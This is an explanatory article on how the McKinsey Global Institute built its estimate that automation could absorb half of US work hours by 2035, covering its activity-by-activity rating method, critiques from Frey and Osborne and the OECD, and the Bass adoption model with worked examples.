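# How McKinsey estimated that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035

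## The estimate and the terms needed to read it

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the economics research arm of the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. On 29 September 2026 it published *Workforce in motion: Skills and pathways to future jobs in the United States*, an 82-page study of how automation may change US work over the next decade. María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis wrote the study. Press headlines featured one of its estimates, that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035. Work hours are the paid hours that people work in the US economy.

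That wording comes from Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, a column for finance executives that Fortune ran on 12 October. Her text put the share at "more than half" and immediately added that this did not mean half the workforce would disappear. But the study's summary opens with the roughly 11 million workers who may have to leave a shrinking occupation, then covers wages, credentials and skills. A Fortune news story of 3 October, Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, also led with jobs, giving figures of about 36 million lost by 2035 and about 41 million created. Readers that month could therefore find figures for 2035 in either hours or jobs, with no obvious way to convert between them.

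MGI counts hours because most jobs mix work that a machine can do with work that it can't. Counting jobs would mean classifying each one as either automatable or not. By counting hours, MGI can estimate that a machine could do a quarter of someone's weekly work, and it doesn't have to predict what happens to that person.

"Automation" also covers more than AI. Ramírez and colleagues define it as the use of technology for work activities that would otherwise take human effort. This includes ordinary software and factory machinery as well as the language models that prompted most of the recent debate.

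### Potential, adoption and labor demand

MGI distinguishes three quantities that news reports often merge. Technical automation potential is the share of work hours that technology could in theory perform, regardless of cost or whether anyone uses it. Automation adoption is the share of work hours that employers have automated by a given date. Labor demand is the number of workers employers need, counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one.

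Technical automation potential can be much higher than actual adoption. In an invented example, a hundred clerks at various firms each work 40 hours a week and spend ten of them typing up forms. Software already on the market can do this typing. The technical automation potential is therefore 1,000 of 4,000 weekly hours, or 25 percent, even if no firm ever buys the software.

Suppose that by 2035 the employers of sixty of the clerks have bought the software. Adoption is then 600 hours, or 15 percent. The other forty clerks still type, perhaps because their wages are low or because their firms keep records on paper. Employers decide how to use the 600 hours. Some have their clerks check the software's output or answer calls that nobody had time for, while others don't replace a clerk who retires. If the firms do without 240 of the 600 hours, labor demand falls by six full-time jobs, or 6 percent,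 even though the software does 15 percent of the work and could do 25 percent.

Clerks belong to what MGI calls office and administrative support, the broad occupational group with the largest projected job losses in its study. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a commentary written with Eric Kutcher, McKinsey's chair for North America, Catlin (2026) wrote that automation could take on 80 percent of that group's hours. He gives the example of an administrative assistant with ten years in the job. She could stay employed by moving up to project manager, since she already plans, schedules and documents decisions, tasks that fill about 58 percent of a project manager's work. Others may stay in their jobs as the work changes, so automating 80 percent of the hours would not mean eliminating 80 percent of the jobs, as Estrada pointed out.

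*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours. This is MGI's best-known figure for technical potential. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues compared what machines can do, including machines that had only worked in a laboratory, with the level of human proficiency each task requires. They assigned 44 of the 57 percentage points to "agents" and 13 to "robots".

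MGI's research uses "agent" and "robot" unusually broadly. In the AI industry, an agent is usually a language model that carries out a multistep task with little supervision. Yee and colleagues use the word for every machine that does nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, so a conventional payroll program would count. Robots are all machines that do physical work, including self-driving vehicles and the disk-shaped machines that clean warehouse floors.

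The split between agents and robots follows from the kinds of work Americans do. Nonphysical work fills about two-thirds of US work hours. Roughly a third of that work draws on social and emotional skills, which MGI judged in 2025 to be mostly beyond AI's capabilities. The rest is about 44 percent of all hours, the same share MGI assigned to agents. Physical work fills about 35 percent of all hours, and the 13 percent assigned to robots is a little over a third of that.

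Yee and colleagues warned that the 57 percent was not a forecast of job losses, but some coverage missed this distinction. The trade publication HRreview ran its story under the headline *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns*, which changed hours to jobs and presented a theoretical ceiling as a warning about replacement. The same article later reported McKinsey's view that in most cases AI would change jobs rather than eliminate them outright.

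Adoption lags behind technical potential. Yee and colleagues attribute the lag to policy choices, labor costs, the expense of implementation and the time it takes to develop a working product. Cloud computing, one of their examples, was widely available from the mid-2000s, yet in 2023 only about one in five companies ran most of their applications on it. The McKinsey Global Institute's estimates of adoption have therefore been well below its estimates of potential. *A new future of work*, its earlier study of Europe and the United States, estimated that automation could absorb up to 30 percent of current work hours by 2030 in a midpoint scenario, halfway between fast and slow adoption.

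The 2026 headline figure of "more than half" by 2035 is easy to misread because it is so close to the previous year's 57 percent. The 57 percent describes what the machines of 2025 could do and has no target year, whereas the newer figure is best read as an estimate of how much automation will be in use by 2035. If technology had stopped improving in 2025, employers would have to use nearly all of its potential within ten years to automate half of all hours, and Yee and colleagues thought adoption might take decades. The two figures are much easier to reconcile if the potential keeps growing, as MGI expects.

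A later McKinsey report supports that reading and links the headline estimate to labor demand. The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, another of the firm's research groups, released the report on 20 November 2026 to build on *Workforce in motion*. According to Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, the report projects that automation could remove an average of 21 percent of current US work hours by 2035. This is less than the total share of hours automated because McKinsey counts only some of those hours as displaced, meaning that employers need fewer people. In the remaining hours, the technology augments workers, who keep doing the job with its help. The displaced part is 36 percent of the automated hours for Asian workers, 37 percent for White workers, 40 percent for Black workers and 41 percent for Latino workers.

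If 21 percent of all hours disappear, and they make up 36 to 41 percent of the hours that automation takes over, then automation takes over roughly 51 to 58 percent of all hours. That matches Estrada's "more than half", but the November report builds on the September study, so the match is not independent evidence that the estimate is right. On McKinsey's assumptions, employers' need for labor falls by well under half of the automated hours.

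McKinsey expects automation to replace people most readily where work is standardized and easy to check, and where mistakes do little harm. Its example, as Gioino relates it, contrasts a routine question about a bill with a change to a patient's medication dose. Electronic spreadsheets are an earlier case of technology replacing some workers but not others. They came on the market in the late 1970s and do in seconds what used to take an accounting clerk a day. Ramírez and colleagues note that the clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared while the accountants stayed, and that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects accountancy to grow faster than the average occupation over the next decade.

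### From work activities to a national total

MGI has built up its method since 2017, and the raw material is a public source. O*NET is the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. It breaks occupations down into work activities (the official term is "detailed work activities"), each a single item of work, and these are what MGI rates. The calculation then has four steps:

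1. MGI lists the work activities that make up each occupation and estimates how many hours workers spend on each.
2. It works out which capabilities an activity requires, from a set of 18 human abilities such as logical reasoning and fine motor skill, and compares the level required with the level that machines have reached. The hours in activities that machines could perform give the technical automation potential.
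3. It estimates when employers will put the technology to use, allowing for the time and money it takes to build and install and for the wages it would save. From there, use spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few employers are left to convert. Early and late scenarios set the fast and slow limits.
4. It adds up the automated hours for each occupation and then for the whole economy. The 2026 study sorts occupations into 22 occupational groups, which are the 23 major groups of the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the military.

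The fourth step produces the estimate that automation could absorb half of US work hours. To estimate the fall in labor demand, MGI must also make a judgment about displaced and augmented hours. To estimate the number of jobs in 2035, it must then add the demand that economic growth creates. A critic could therefore accept the estimate of hours but dispute the estimate of jobs.

The order of the steps also matters because many occupations share the same activities, so a mistaken rating in the second step affects all of them. If MGI overrates machines' ability to prepare documents, for example, the error appears in the estimate for every occupation that involves preparing documents. A job may also be more than the sum of its activities, since somebody has to decide what to do next and notice when one piece of work has spoiled another. MGI's earlier studies rated activities one by one, but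 in 2025 Yee and colleagues widened the analysis to whole workflows, the sequences in which people and machines hand work to one another.

### The institute's funding and the status of its numbers

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) dates from 1990. Its 2025 report says that no business, government or other institution commissions or funds MGI's work. McKinsey's partners pay for all of it, MGI's directors and partners make the editorial decisions, and anyone can read the results for free.

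So no outside client has paid for the half-of-hours figure, but the money still comes from people with an interest in the subject. McKinsey sells advice to companies and governments, including on how to use AI, and the partners who fund MGI earn their living from that business. MGI also shares staff with the firm. Catlin, one of the five authors, is both a senior partner of McKinsey and a director of MGI. McKinsey's *workforce development* page lists an older MGI report on automation, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, beside articles on how to train workers and run a workforce system. Yee and colleagues also estimated that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, and they made that sum depend largely on how companies redesign their workflows, a job for which companies often hire consultants.

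This is a good reason to examine the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. In a footnote to their figure of 11 million workers, Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". That set of assumptions is called the base case. Under other assumptions, the figure ranges from six million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much adoption reduces the number of workers they need. In the example of the hundred clerks, adoption corresponds to the sixty whose employers bought the software, and the reduction in workers needed corresponds to the 240 hours that the firms chose to do without.

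## 2017: Measuring what machines could do, activity by activity

The rating method behind MGI's estimate for 2035 goes back to *A future that works*, its January 2017 study of automation in 46 countries. James Manyika, Michael Chui and their colleagues measured technical automation potential, counting only technology that had already been demonstrated.

MGI used the O*NET database to split about 800 US occupations into about 2,000 work activities. A retail salesperson, for instance, greets customers, answers questions about products, demonstrates how they work, cleans the work area and processes sales. Several of these activities also occur in other occupations. Receptionists and waiters greet customers too, so MGI could rate greeting once and use the rating for all three. O*NET also has about 20,000 narrower task descriptions, each specific to one occupation, and rating those would have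 taken about ten times as many judgments.

### Eighteen capabilities

A panel of engineers could have voted on each activity, yes or no. MGI took a longer route and compared machines with people on each of the 18 capabilities, which fall into five families:

| Family | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Sensory perception (sight, hearing and touch together) |
| Cognitive | Recognizing known patterns; generating new patterns; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimization and planning; creativity; retrieving information; coordinating with several people or machines; presenting output |
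| Natural language | Understanding language; generating language |
| Social and emotional | Sensing emotions and social cues; reasoning about them; responding to them |
| Physical | Fine motor skill; gross motor skill; navigation; mobility |

A clerk who tells an invoice from a receipt is recognizing a known pattern, while a scientist who forms a hypothesis is generating a new one. Presenting output means delivering a result in some form other than language, such as a chart. Navigation means finding a route, and mobility means physically moving along it, so a car's satellite navigation system has navigation but not mobility. The three social capabilities are used in sequence. A shop assistant notices that a customer is annoyed, works out why, and then finds the right tone for a reply.

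For each activity, the researchers decided whether it required a given capability. If it did, they rated the level required as below the human median, roughly at the median, or high (about the top quarter of people). They based these requirements on how people do the work now, then rated existing technology on the same scale. With 2,000 activities and 18 capabilities, the grid has 36,000 cells, though many are blank because the activity doesn't need the capability. Typing a letter, for example, requires no navigation. MGI's own team made the ratings and drew on industry experts for scenarios of how fast technology would improve in each capability.

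An activity counts as automatable only if technology reaches the required level in every capability the activity needs. When a customer called to dispute a bill in 2017, for example, a computer could find the account faster than a clerk, but it couldn't reliably follow a long, angry explanation or judge when to apologize. The whole call therefore counts as human work, including the minutes spent looking up the account.

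Because of this rule, measured potential moves in jumps. Years of progress in retrieving information would not change the rating of that phone call. One advance in understanding language could then make the call automatable, along with every other activity for which machines lacked only that capability, in every occupation where those activities occur. This helps explain how generative AI could later raise MGI's estimates so quickly.

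### From ratings to a percentage

Once each activity has its rating, the rest is a weighted average. For a single occupation:

Potential of the occupation = the sum, over all its activities, of (share of working time × A)

Here A is 1 if technology could perform the activity and 0 if it couldn't. A hypothetical administrative assistant spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on documents and data, 8 on scheduling, 10 dealing with people, and 6 on physical handling such as sorting mail and stocking the supply room. If technology matches every capability needed for the first two activities but not for the other two, the potential is (16 + 8) / 40, or 60 percent.

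If machines later reach the required level of language and social skill, the ten hours the assistant spends with people also become automatable. The automation potential then rises to 34 of 40 hours, or 85 percent, even though the assistant's week hasn't changed.

The national figure is an average of the occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

National potential = the sum, over all occupations, of (share of employment × potential of the occupation)

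Suppose a small town employs 300 such assistants, with a potential of 60 percent, and 100 home care aides, with a potential of 20 percent. If they all work the same hours, the town's potential is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 percent. A simple average of the two occupations would give 40 percent, which is too low because it ignores that there are three times as many assistants as aides.

Applied to the real economy in 2017, this arithmetic gave a potential of about 49 percent of working time worldwide and 46 percent in the United States. Manyika and colleagues also grouped the activities into seven types, and their US results show where the 46 percent came from:

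| Type of activity | Share of US working time | Share of that time with automation potential |
|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% |
| Applying expertise to decisions, planning and creative work | 14% | 18% |
| Dealing with customers, suppliers and others | 16% | 20% |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% |
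| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% |

Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the products gives 46 percent. The last three rows account for about half of working time but roughly 36 of the 46 percentage points. Predictable physical work, such as running a packing line, contributed more than any other type. Expert and creative work scored low, and of the 2017 findings, this one has held up least well.

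Machines could perform all of the activities in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but they could perform at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. This suggested that automation would change many more jobs than it would take over entirely.

### Rating whole occupations instead

Just over three years earlier, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) had estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerisation. The closeness to MGI's 46 percent is a coincidence, since Frey and Osborne counted jobs and MGI counted hours.

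For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read each occupation's tasks and job description and gave it a 1 or a 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, with enough data, could do all of its tasks. They chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about.

To extend these labels to 702 occupations, they chose nine O*NET variables to represent "bottlenecks", the kinds of work they expected would remain difficult for machines. Three variables cover perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two cover creativity, namely originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four cover social intelligence and are social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Most of the variables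 have a scale with concrete examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and performing open-heart surgery is high.

They then fitted a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labeled examples, to the 70 occupations. For any occupation, the model turns the nine variables into a single score *f*, and the score into a probability:

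Probability of being automatable = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. Frey and Osborne classed every occupation above 70 percent as high risk and added up the number of people working in them.

Each percentage is the model's probability that an occupation belongs with those the researchers had marked as fully automatable. The 92 percent for retail salespeople is easy to misread as the share of their work that a machine could do. Once an occupation passes 70 percent, everyone in it counts toward the 47 percent, however varied their work is.

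Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) challenged that last step in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks an automation potential of 98 percent, yet only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, the share was 4 percent.

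To allow for such differences, Arntz and colleagues used an international survey of adult skills in which individual workers report what they do on the job. They attached Frey and Osborne's ratings to the US respondents, but the survey recorded occupations only in broad classes, so each worker matched several possible ratings. The economists therefore modeled how the ratings varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, such as education and income, gave more weight to whichever rating best fitted each worker, and reran the model until the weights settled. They then used the model to predict a rating for each worker. Only 9 percent of US workers had a predicted rating of 70 percent or more.

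The drop from 47 to 9 percent is a weaker refutation than it looks. The OECD economists built on Frey and Osborne's ratings, so if the Oxford group misjudged what machines can do, the 9 percent figure reflects the same mistake. Part of the drop may also be a statistical effect, because predictions from this kind of model tend to cluster closer to the middle than the values it was fitted to, so fewer exceed a fixed cutoff. But the exercise shows how much the 47 percent figure depended on treating everyone in an occupation as alike. A later OECD study, according to a summary reposted by the Center for Jobs, gave 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries a 70 percent or higher probability of automation, and a further 32 percent a probability between 50 and 70 percent.

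MGI's 46 percent is compatible with few jobs being highly automatable. If ten workers each spend 46 percent of their time on work a machine could do, 46 percent of their hours could be automated, but none of their jobs is close to being fully automatable. MGI found that fewer than 5 percent of occupations were entirely automatable, which is closer to the OECD economists' result than to Frey and Osborne's. The numbers can't be converted exactly, because MGI's percentages are shares of time and the others are based on the probability that a job could be automated.

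MGI still assumed that every bookkeeper does the same activities and divides their time among them in the same way, a simplification that the OECD economists had criticized. As long as the average is right, this causes less error in a total of hours than in a count of jobs. Suppose half of all bookkeepers could hand 80 percent of their work to a machine and the other half could hand over 40 percent. The average of 60 percent would give the correct total of hours, but a count of jobs above a 70 percent threshold would include none of the bookkeepers when it should include half.

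MGI's worldwide figure is less reliable than its US figure because it relied on American descriptions of work. Arntz and colleagues found that the share of highly automatable jobs ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria, and that the mix of industries and occupations explained little of the gap between other countries and the United States. Workers in the same industry or occupation did different things from country to country.

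### Dividing a job into activities

Even for the United States, the division of time is an estimate. Workers who fill in the government's survey report how often they do a task, not how long it takes. O*NET's *Task Categories* lists their possible answers on a seven-point scale, with "Daily", "Several times daily" and "Hourly or more" at the top. A receptionist who takes a two-minute call every hour spends 16 minutes of an eight-hour day on the phone, while a payroll clerk who checks the accounts once a day may need three hours for it. The calls rank higher on the scale but take much less time, so MGI had to estimate the hours.

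An error in the estimated hours affects the result only if it shifts time between activities machines could do and activities they couldn't. Suppose the administrative assistant really spends 12 hours on documents instead of 16. If the other four hours go to scheduling, her automation potential is still 60 percent, because machines could do both activities. If they go to dealing with people, it falls to 50 percent. Across 800 occupations, many such errors should offset one another, but a shared bias wouldn't. If the estimates gave too much time to brief, frequent computer chores in every office job, the national figure would be too high, and finding out would take something like a time diary from each occupation.

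Adding up activities one at a time can also overstate the hours a machine would save, and better timing wouldn't fix this, because activities in a real job depend on one another. A clerk who enters invoices may notice that a supplier's bank details have changed and call to check before the firm pays a fraudster. The list of activities doesn't include noticing the change. If software takes over the invoices, either it has to catch the change or someone has to review its work, which takes hours that today's description of the job doesn't include.

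MGI's list of capabilities partly answers this point because it includes coordination with others, so an activity that requires coordination counts as automatable only if machines can do that too. Historical evidence also supports analyzing work by task. Arntz and colleagues cite research on earlier computerization which found that most of the adjustment came from changes in people's tasks within occupations, and less from employment moving between occupations. Workers and employers evidently can rearrange the tasks in a job, but adding up activities doesn't account for the cost of doing so.

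An employer can also rearrange the work to suit the machine, and then the sum may be too low. MGI based its requirements on how people do an activity now, but a machine may not need the same abilities. *The Future of Employment* gives the example of Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012. Its robots didn't have to recognize their surroundings as a person would, because they could find their position from bar codes the company stuck on the floor. Builders do something similar when they assemble parts of a house in a factory, where a robot can repeat the same movement without having to deal with uneven ground or changing weather.

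The task descriptions themselves can make a clear rating difficult. In March 2026, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues pointed out in *Where can AI be used* that many of O*NET's tasks are compounds, so it is often hard to tell which element of a task matters in a given case. The group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke about 20,000 task descriptions into about 16,000 simpler activities, each a verb with an object, and arranged them in a hierarchy. For example, a laboratory task about selecting banding methods to identify pairs of chromosomes contains the simpler activity "select method", which is a kind of deciding. Smaller activities are easier to judge, but more of the job falls between them, as when the clerk noticed the bank details.

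### Checking the experts

All these calculations depend on subjective judgments of what machines can do. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne warned that such judgments are often impossible to replicate and that researchers may unconsciously bend the data to fit their beliefs. They hoped to limit this by labeling only the occupations they felt sure of and by using the nine O*NET variables to correct mistakes in the labels.

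*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from the US think tank American Action Forum, disputes the first of these safeguards. It argues that choosing only cases everyone agrees on doesn't remove bias, because a whole group can share a mistaken belief. It also notes that the experts had labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave servers a 94 percent chance of automation. By Frey and Osborne's reasoning, the model may have corrected a bad label. But servers were among the 70 occupations they had felt most confident about, so either that confidence was misplaced or the model's nine variables fail to capture what a server does.

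Readers could spot this contradiction because the labels and the probabilities were both available. MGI's 2017 study is harder to check this way because it gave results for types of work and for occupations but didn't print the grid of ratings behind them. Splitting the judgment into thousands of small parts helps because "can a machine understand speech as well as the median person?" is a more precise question than "can a machine do this job?", and a test can come closer to settling it. But the parts aren't independent, since a single rating of how well machines understand language affects every activity that requires that ability.

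Ranking occupations without human judgment has worked badly. Before Frey and Osborne, economists studying which jobs could move overseas tried ranking occupations purely by their O*NET scores. Some of the rankings were clearly backward. According to a review cited in *The Future of Employment*, they put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad, and data entry keyers and telephone operators among those that were virtually impossible to move. O*NET's designers built it to describe occupations in general, not to measure automation or offshoring, so somebody has to decide which scores matter and why.

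The experts' record since 2013 is mixed. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over jobs needing a high degree of creative or social intelligence within a decade or two. They noted that the best programs of the day failed to convince judges that they were human, even in text-only conversations. Language models have since made that observation out of date. The forecast for physical work has held up better. Frey and Osborne expected robots to keep struggling with irregular objects, and in November 2025 Yee and colleagues, in MGI's report on agents and robots, still assigned robots only a little over a third of the hours in physical work.

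Evidence now comes from products on the market as well as from opinion. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications and a worldwide count of 20.8 million robots by the activities they perform or help to perform. Of the applications, 92 percent fell into 6.8 percent of the activities, and the three activities with the most applications were generating images, creating content and making video. By market value, 72 percent of all the AI systems, including robots, were for work with information and 12 percent were for physical work.

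In 2017, MGI found a very different pattern, in which predictable physical work had the highest automation potential and creative work ranked near the bottom. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since MGI counts ordinary factory machinery as automation and the newer study covers only AI software and robots. The rest probably reflects real change in what machines can do, especially in writing and making images.

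The number of products on the market is an imperfect measure of automation potential. An image generator may help a designer with a first sketch but leave the rest of the activity to her, so the activity isn't automatable in MGI's sense even though a product exists. A lack of products doesn't prove that an activity can't be automated, either. Cai and colleagues found no applications for authorizing or assigning, and they suggest that concerns about accountability may be one reason. Software could approve a routine expense claim today if a manager were willing to let it. MGI would count that time toward technical potential, but a survey of products would miss it.

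## 2017 to 2024: Modelling how fast employers adopt automation

In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) estimated that machines could do about half of the world's paid work. It needed a second model to estimate when employers would automate that work. MGI kept the same basic approach over the next seven years while updating the inputs, and in May 2024 it published the central equation in the appendix to *A new future of work*.

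Each work activity passes through four stages in this model. First, machines must reach the level the activity requires in every capability it uses. A developer must then build a product and fit it into employers' existing systems. Next, the product has to become cheaper than the workers who do the activity now. After that, its use spreads among employers. A McKinsey slide of the resulting curves lists four matching settings: technical automation potential, integration timelines, economic feasibility and technology diffusion rates.

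### From a capability to a product worth buying

The first stage extends the 2017 ratings into the future. For each of the 18 capabilities, MGI drew up scenarios of when technology would reach each level of proficiency. An activity needs all of its capabilities at once, so it becomes technically automatable only when technology reaches the required level in the last of them. As an example with invented dates, suppose that computers handling the disputed bill could find the account by 2000, follow a long, angry explanation by 2022 and judge when to apologize by 2024. The call would become technically automatable in 2024.

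Employers still can't buy the software at that point, because a developer has to combine the three abilities in one product, connect it to the phone line and the billing records, and test it on real complaints. MGI noted in 2024 that some technologies are easier to integrate than others. Software that answers calls needs access to a few databases, whereas a robot that restocks shelves also needs hardware, maintenance and a shop layout it can move through. If the call software takes two years to build, it comes on the market in 2026.

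Employers then compare the product's price per hour of work replaced with what they pay people. That price depends heavily on how common the work is. A product that costs $10 million to develop adds $100 to the cost of each hour if it replaces 100,000 hours, but only $1 if it replaces ten million. People can therefore keep doing a rare activity long after machines could do it, because too few employers need it.

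Wages also affect when adoption starts, because employers compare them with the cost of the software. Suppose the call software costs $18 per hour of work replaced in 2026 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year. A call center that pays its staff $30 an hour has a reason to buy it immediately, while one that pays $12 has to wait until 2030, when the price drops to about $11.80. The lower wage delays the start of adoption by four years for the same work and software.

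The same thing happens between occupations in one country. A lawyer and a file clerk may both search through old documents, but an hour of the lawyer's time costs more, so software that does the searching pays for itself earlier when it saves the lawyer's time.

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (December 2017) applied the model to 46 countries. In its midpoint scenario, automation displaced 9 percent of current work in India by 2030, 16 percent in China, 23 percent in the United States, 24 percent in Germany and 26 percent in Japan. MGI attributed the differences to wage rates and to the mix of activities in each country, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wages. India has far more small farmers than Japan, and much of their work is physical and done in unpredictable settings, which would make it hard to automate at any wage.

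Comparing the cost of automation with wages also leaves out some reasons to automate. MGI acknowledged in 2017 that companies may want better quality or larger scale as well as lower labor costs. A bank might pay more for software than for a night clerk if the software can answer a thousand customers at once. MGI also warned that automation could put downward pressure on wages if displaced workers took a long time to find new jobs, and cheaper labor would give other employers less reason to automate.

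### The Bass model

Once a product is worth buying, employers still don't all buy it on the same day. MGI models this last stage with a formula that Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables such as refrigerators. Forecasters have since used it for many kinds of product and technology. It is usually written in this form:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of employers that have adopted the product by time *t*, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. Since 1 − F(t) is the share that haven't adopted yet, the left side is the rate at which those employers adopt. On the right side, *p* is the rate at which they would adopt with nobody to copy, for instance because they read about the product or a salesperson calls. The second term, qF(t), is the additional rate from copying other employers. It grows as more employers adopt, and *q* measures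 how strong the effect is.

The adoption curve is S-shaped because growth depends on both how fast the remaining employers adopt and how many remain. If *p* = 0.04 and *q* = 0.47, adoption initially rises by about four percentage points a year. When half of employers have adopted, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.04 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 27.5 percent a year, so adoption rises by almost 14 points a year. At 90 percent adoption, the remaining employers adopt at an even faster rate, but so few are left that the total rises by less than five points a year.

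The formula also gives the time it takes to reach half adoption. Because f(t) is the rate of change of F(t), the equation says that dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F). Moving everything that contains F to one side and splitting the fraction gives:

[q / (p + qF) + 1 / (1 − F)] dF = (p + q) dt

Integrating from zero adoption at time zero then gives:

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

At half adoption, F is 1/2, and the expression inside the logarithm becomes (p + q/2) / (p/2), which simplifies to 2 + q/p. So:

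Time to half adoption = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With the values above, this is ln(13.75) / 0.51, or about 5.1 years. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.17, it is ln(19) / 0.18, or about 16.4 years.

### Five years or sixteen

These two results are close to the limits MGI uses. In the 2024 appendix, adoption takes about five years to reach 50 percent in the earliest scenario and about 16 years in the latest. MGI says its fitted values of *p* and *q* are consistent with the historical adoption curves of "multiple technologies". The appendix doesn't name the technologies or give the fitted values, and refers readers to two 2023 MGI reports for the full method.

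The choice of technologies determines the range. A set of mostly consumer gadgets would probably produce faster adoption curves than a set of industrial equipment, which companies replace only when it wears out.

The following table applies the illustrative values of *p* and *q*, which aren't MGI's own, to a job with a technical automation potential of 60 percent, like the administrative assistant's in the 2017 example. It assumes that this potential stays the same and that all the automatable activities become worth automating at the same time.

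| Years since automation became worthwhile | Fast curve: adoption | Fast curve: share of job's hours automated | Slow curve: adoption | Slow curve: share of job's hours automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 61% | 37% | 10% | 6% |
| 9 | 88% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| 12 | 97% | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| 18 | More than 99% | 60% | 58% | 35% |

Over the roughly nine years between MGI's September 2026 report and 2035, the same job with the same automation potential has either 53 percent or 11 percent of its hours automated, depending only on how fast employers copy one another and how many adopt automation on their own.

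Adoption by 2035 also depends on when it starts, especially on the fast curve. By then, call centers that pay $30 an hour have had nine years to adopt the software, while those that pay $12 have had five, because the software reaches the right price for them four years later. On the fast curve, 88 percent of the high-wage centers have adopted it by 2035, compared with 48 percent of the low-wage ones. On the slow curve, the shares are 18 and 8 percent.

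Two adoption curves can have the same half-adoption time and still differ elsewhere. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.68, half adoption again takes about 5.1 years, but adoption after nine years is 94 percent instead of 88, because fewer employers act on their own at first and more follow others once the product catches on. A reader who knows only the five-year and 16-year limits can therefore reproduce MGI's results approximately but not exactly.

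### Early, late and midpoint scenarios

In MGI's early scenario, all four settings are at the fast end of what MGI considers plausible, so capabilities arrive sooner, integration takes less time, costs fall faster and use spreads more quickly along the S-curve. In the late scenario, all four are at the slow end. In the 2017 version of the model, the share of work hours automated worldwide by 2030 ranged from almost zero to 30 percent, equivalent to about 10 million to 800 million full-time jobs.

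The range is wide partly because its limits combine the extremes of all four settings. If each setting had a one-in-ten chance of reaching its fast extreme, and the four were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 10,000. In practice the settings are related, since better technology is often cheaper and easier to install, so the chance would be higher. MGI doesn't attach probabilities to the limits, which are best read as the edges of what is plausible. It said in 2017 that it was presenting "a set of scenarios (necessarily incomplete)", not a forecast.

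For most of its results, MGI used the midpoint between its fast and slow adoption scenarios. The midpoint averages the amount of automation in a given year, not the dates at which the scenarios reach a given level. In the illustrative example, the fast curve reaches half adoption after 5.1 years and the slow one after 16.4, so the date halfway between them is nearly 11 years. But the average of the two curves passes 50 percent after little more than eight years, because the fast curve is by then above 80 percent. In the early years, the midpoint therefore depends mostly on the fast, optimistic case.

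In 2024, MGI decided that the midpoint might be too fast for Europe, because reaching it by 2030 would have required workers to change occupations at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. So MGI added a slower case, halfway between the midpoint and the late scenario. In this case, about 22 percent of the illustrative job's hours would be automated after nine years, compared with 32 percent at the midpoint.

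This adjustment used evidence from outside the adoption model about how often people had changed occupations in the past. MGI kept the midpoint for the United States, where the required occupation changes were in line with the prepandemic norm. The 2024 study also extended its adoption estimates to 2035, but not its estimates of how many workers would have to change occupation. MGI thought adoption could speed up after 2030, which would be expected if many activities were then entering the steep part of the curve.

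### Half of work activities by 2055

In *A future that works*, MGI also estimated that half of the world's current work activities could be automated by about 2055, but possibly as early as 2035 or as late as 2075.

In MGI's model, automating half of all work hours would take nearly four decades, even though technology could already do about half of the work in 2017 and even the slow S-curve reaches half adoption in 16 years. There are two reasons for this. First, adoption for each activity begins only when a product exists and costs less than the worker. Second, half adoption of the technology available in 2017 would automate only about a quarter of all hours. To reach 50 percent, either nearly every employer has to use that technology or the technical potential has to grow. MGI assumed that it would grow, which also takes time.

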